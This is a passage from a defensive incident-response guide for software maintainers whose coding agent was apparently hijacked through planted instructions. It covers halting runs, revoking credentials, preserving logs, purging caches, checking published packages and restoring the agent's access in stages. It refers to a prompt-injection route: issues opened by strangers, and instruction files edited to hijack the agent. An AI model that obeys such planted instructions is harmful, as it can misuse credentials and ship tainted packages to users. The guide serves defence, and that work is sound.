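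| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancel every credential the agent could reach, starting with publishing and production | Every old credential fails a live test within an hour |
| 3. Preserve logs | Copy the records of all suspect runs to storage the agent can't change | Every item in the first table saved within 24 hours |
| 4. Purge caches | Delete shared caches, saved build files and the agent's stored memory, and wipe reusable runners | No cache or build file from before the halt still in use |
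| 5. Check published packages | Compare each version with a clean build from its tagged commit | Every version since the exposure began accounted for |
| 6. Restore access | Return one power at a time | The original attack fails, followed by two weeks with no unexplained action at each level |

**Stopping a run.** Copilot's "Stop session" button ends the GitHub Actions run, but any commits the agent has already pushed remain. Closing a laptop doesn't stop a session in a cloud sandbox. With staged writes, maintainers must also cancel the job that would carry out the agent's requests. They need to disable the workflow too, or a stranger could start another run by opening another issue.

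**Revoking.** Maintainers can start with the inventory's list of reachable credentials. After cancelling each old credential, they should check that it no longer works, as Cline now does. GitHub's enterprise audit log records token identifiers and permissions, which can help connect a stolen token to the actions taken with it. The logs may also contain credentials that nobody knew the agent had found, and maintainers must revoke those too.

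A fresh runner disappears after its job, and a cancelled job may not finish uploading its files. Streaming logs elsewhere during the run avoids this problem, but a team has to set that up before an incident. The 24-hour target for preserving records leaves a day to spare before Copilot's 48-hour download window closes.

Before purging cache entries, the maintainers should save a list of them and copies of any suspicious ones. GitHub's enterprise audit log records cache deletions made through GitHub's API, so a team can later prove when it made them. The next build will be slower because it has to download everything again.

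**Checking.** The search should go back to the day the weakness appeared, not the day someone noticed it. For Cline, that meant nearly two months of releases. The maintainers should also check merged changes for edits to instruction files and workflows, because a planted instruction could hijack the agent again as soon as it is back in use.

OpenAI replayed its earlier failures before it gave staff limited access again. The library's maintainers could restore the fixing agent's access in stages, first letting it propose changes without making them, then letting it open pull requests, and only later letting a label start it unsupervised. Before each stage, they should repeat the original attack from an outside account and test the repaired boundary with a script.

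Anyone who can merge code should be allowed to halt the agent without asking, since a false alarm only interrupts a run. Revoking credentials can break other jobs, so the team should decide beforehand who can order it. The team can check whether it can meet the first two targets by running a short drill with a harmless agent job and a dummy credential.
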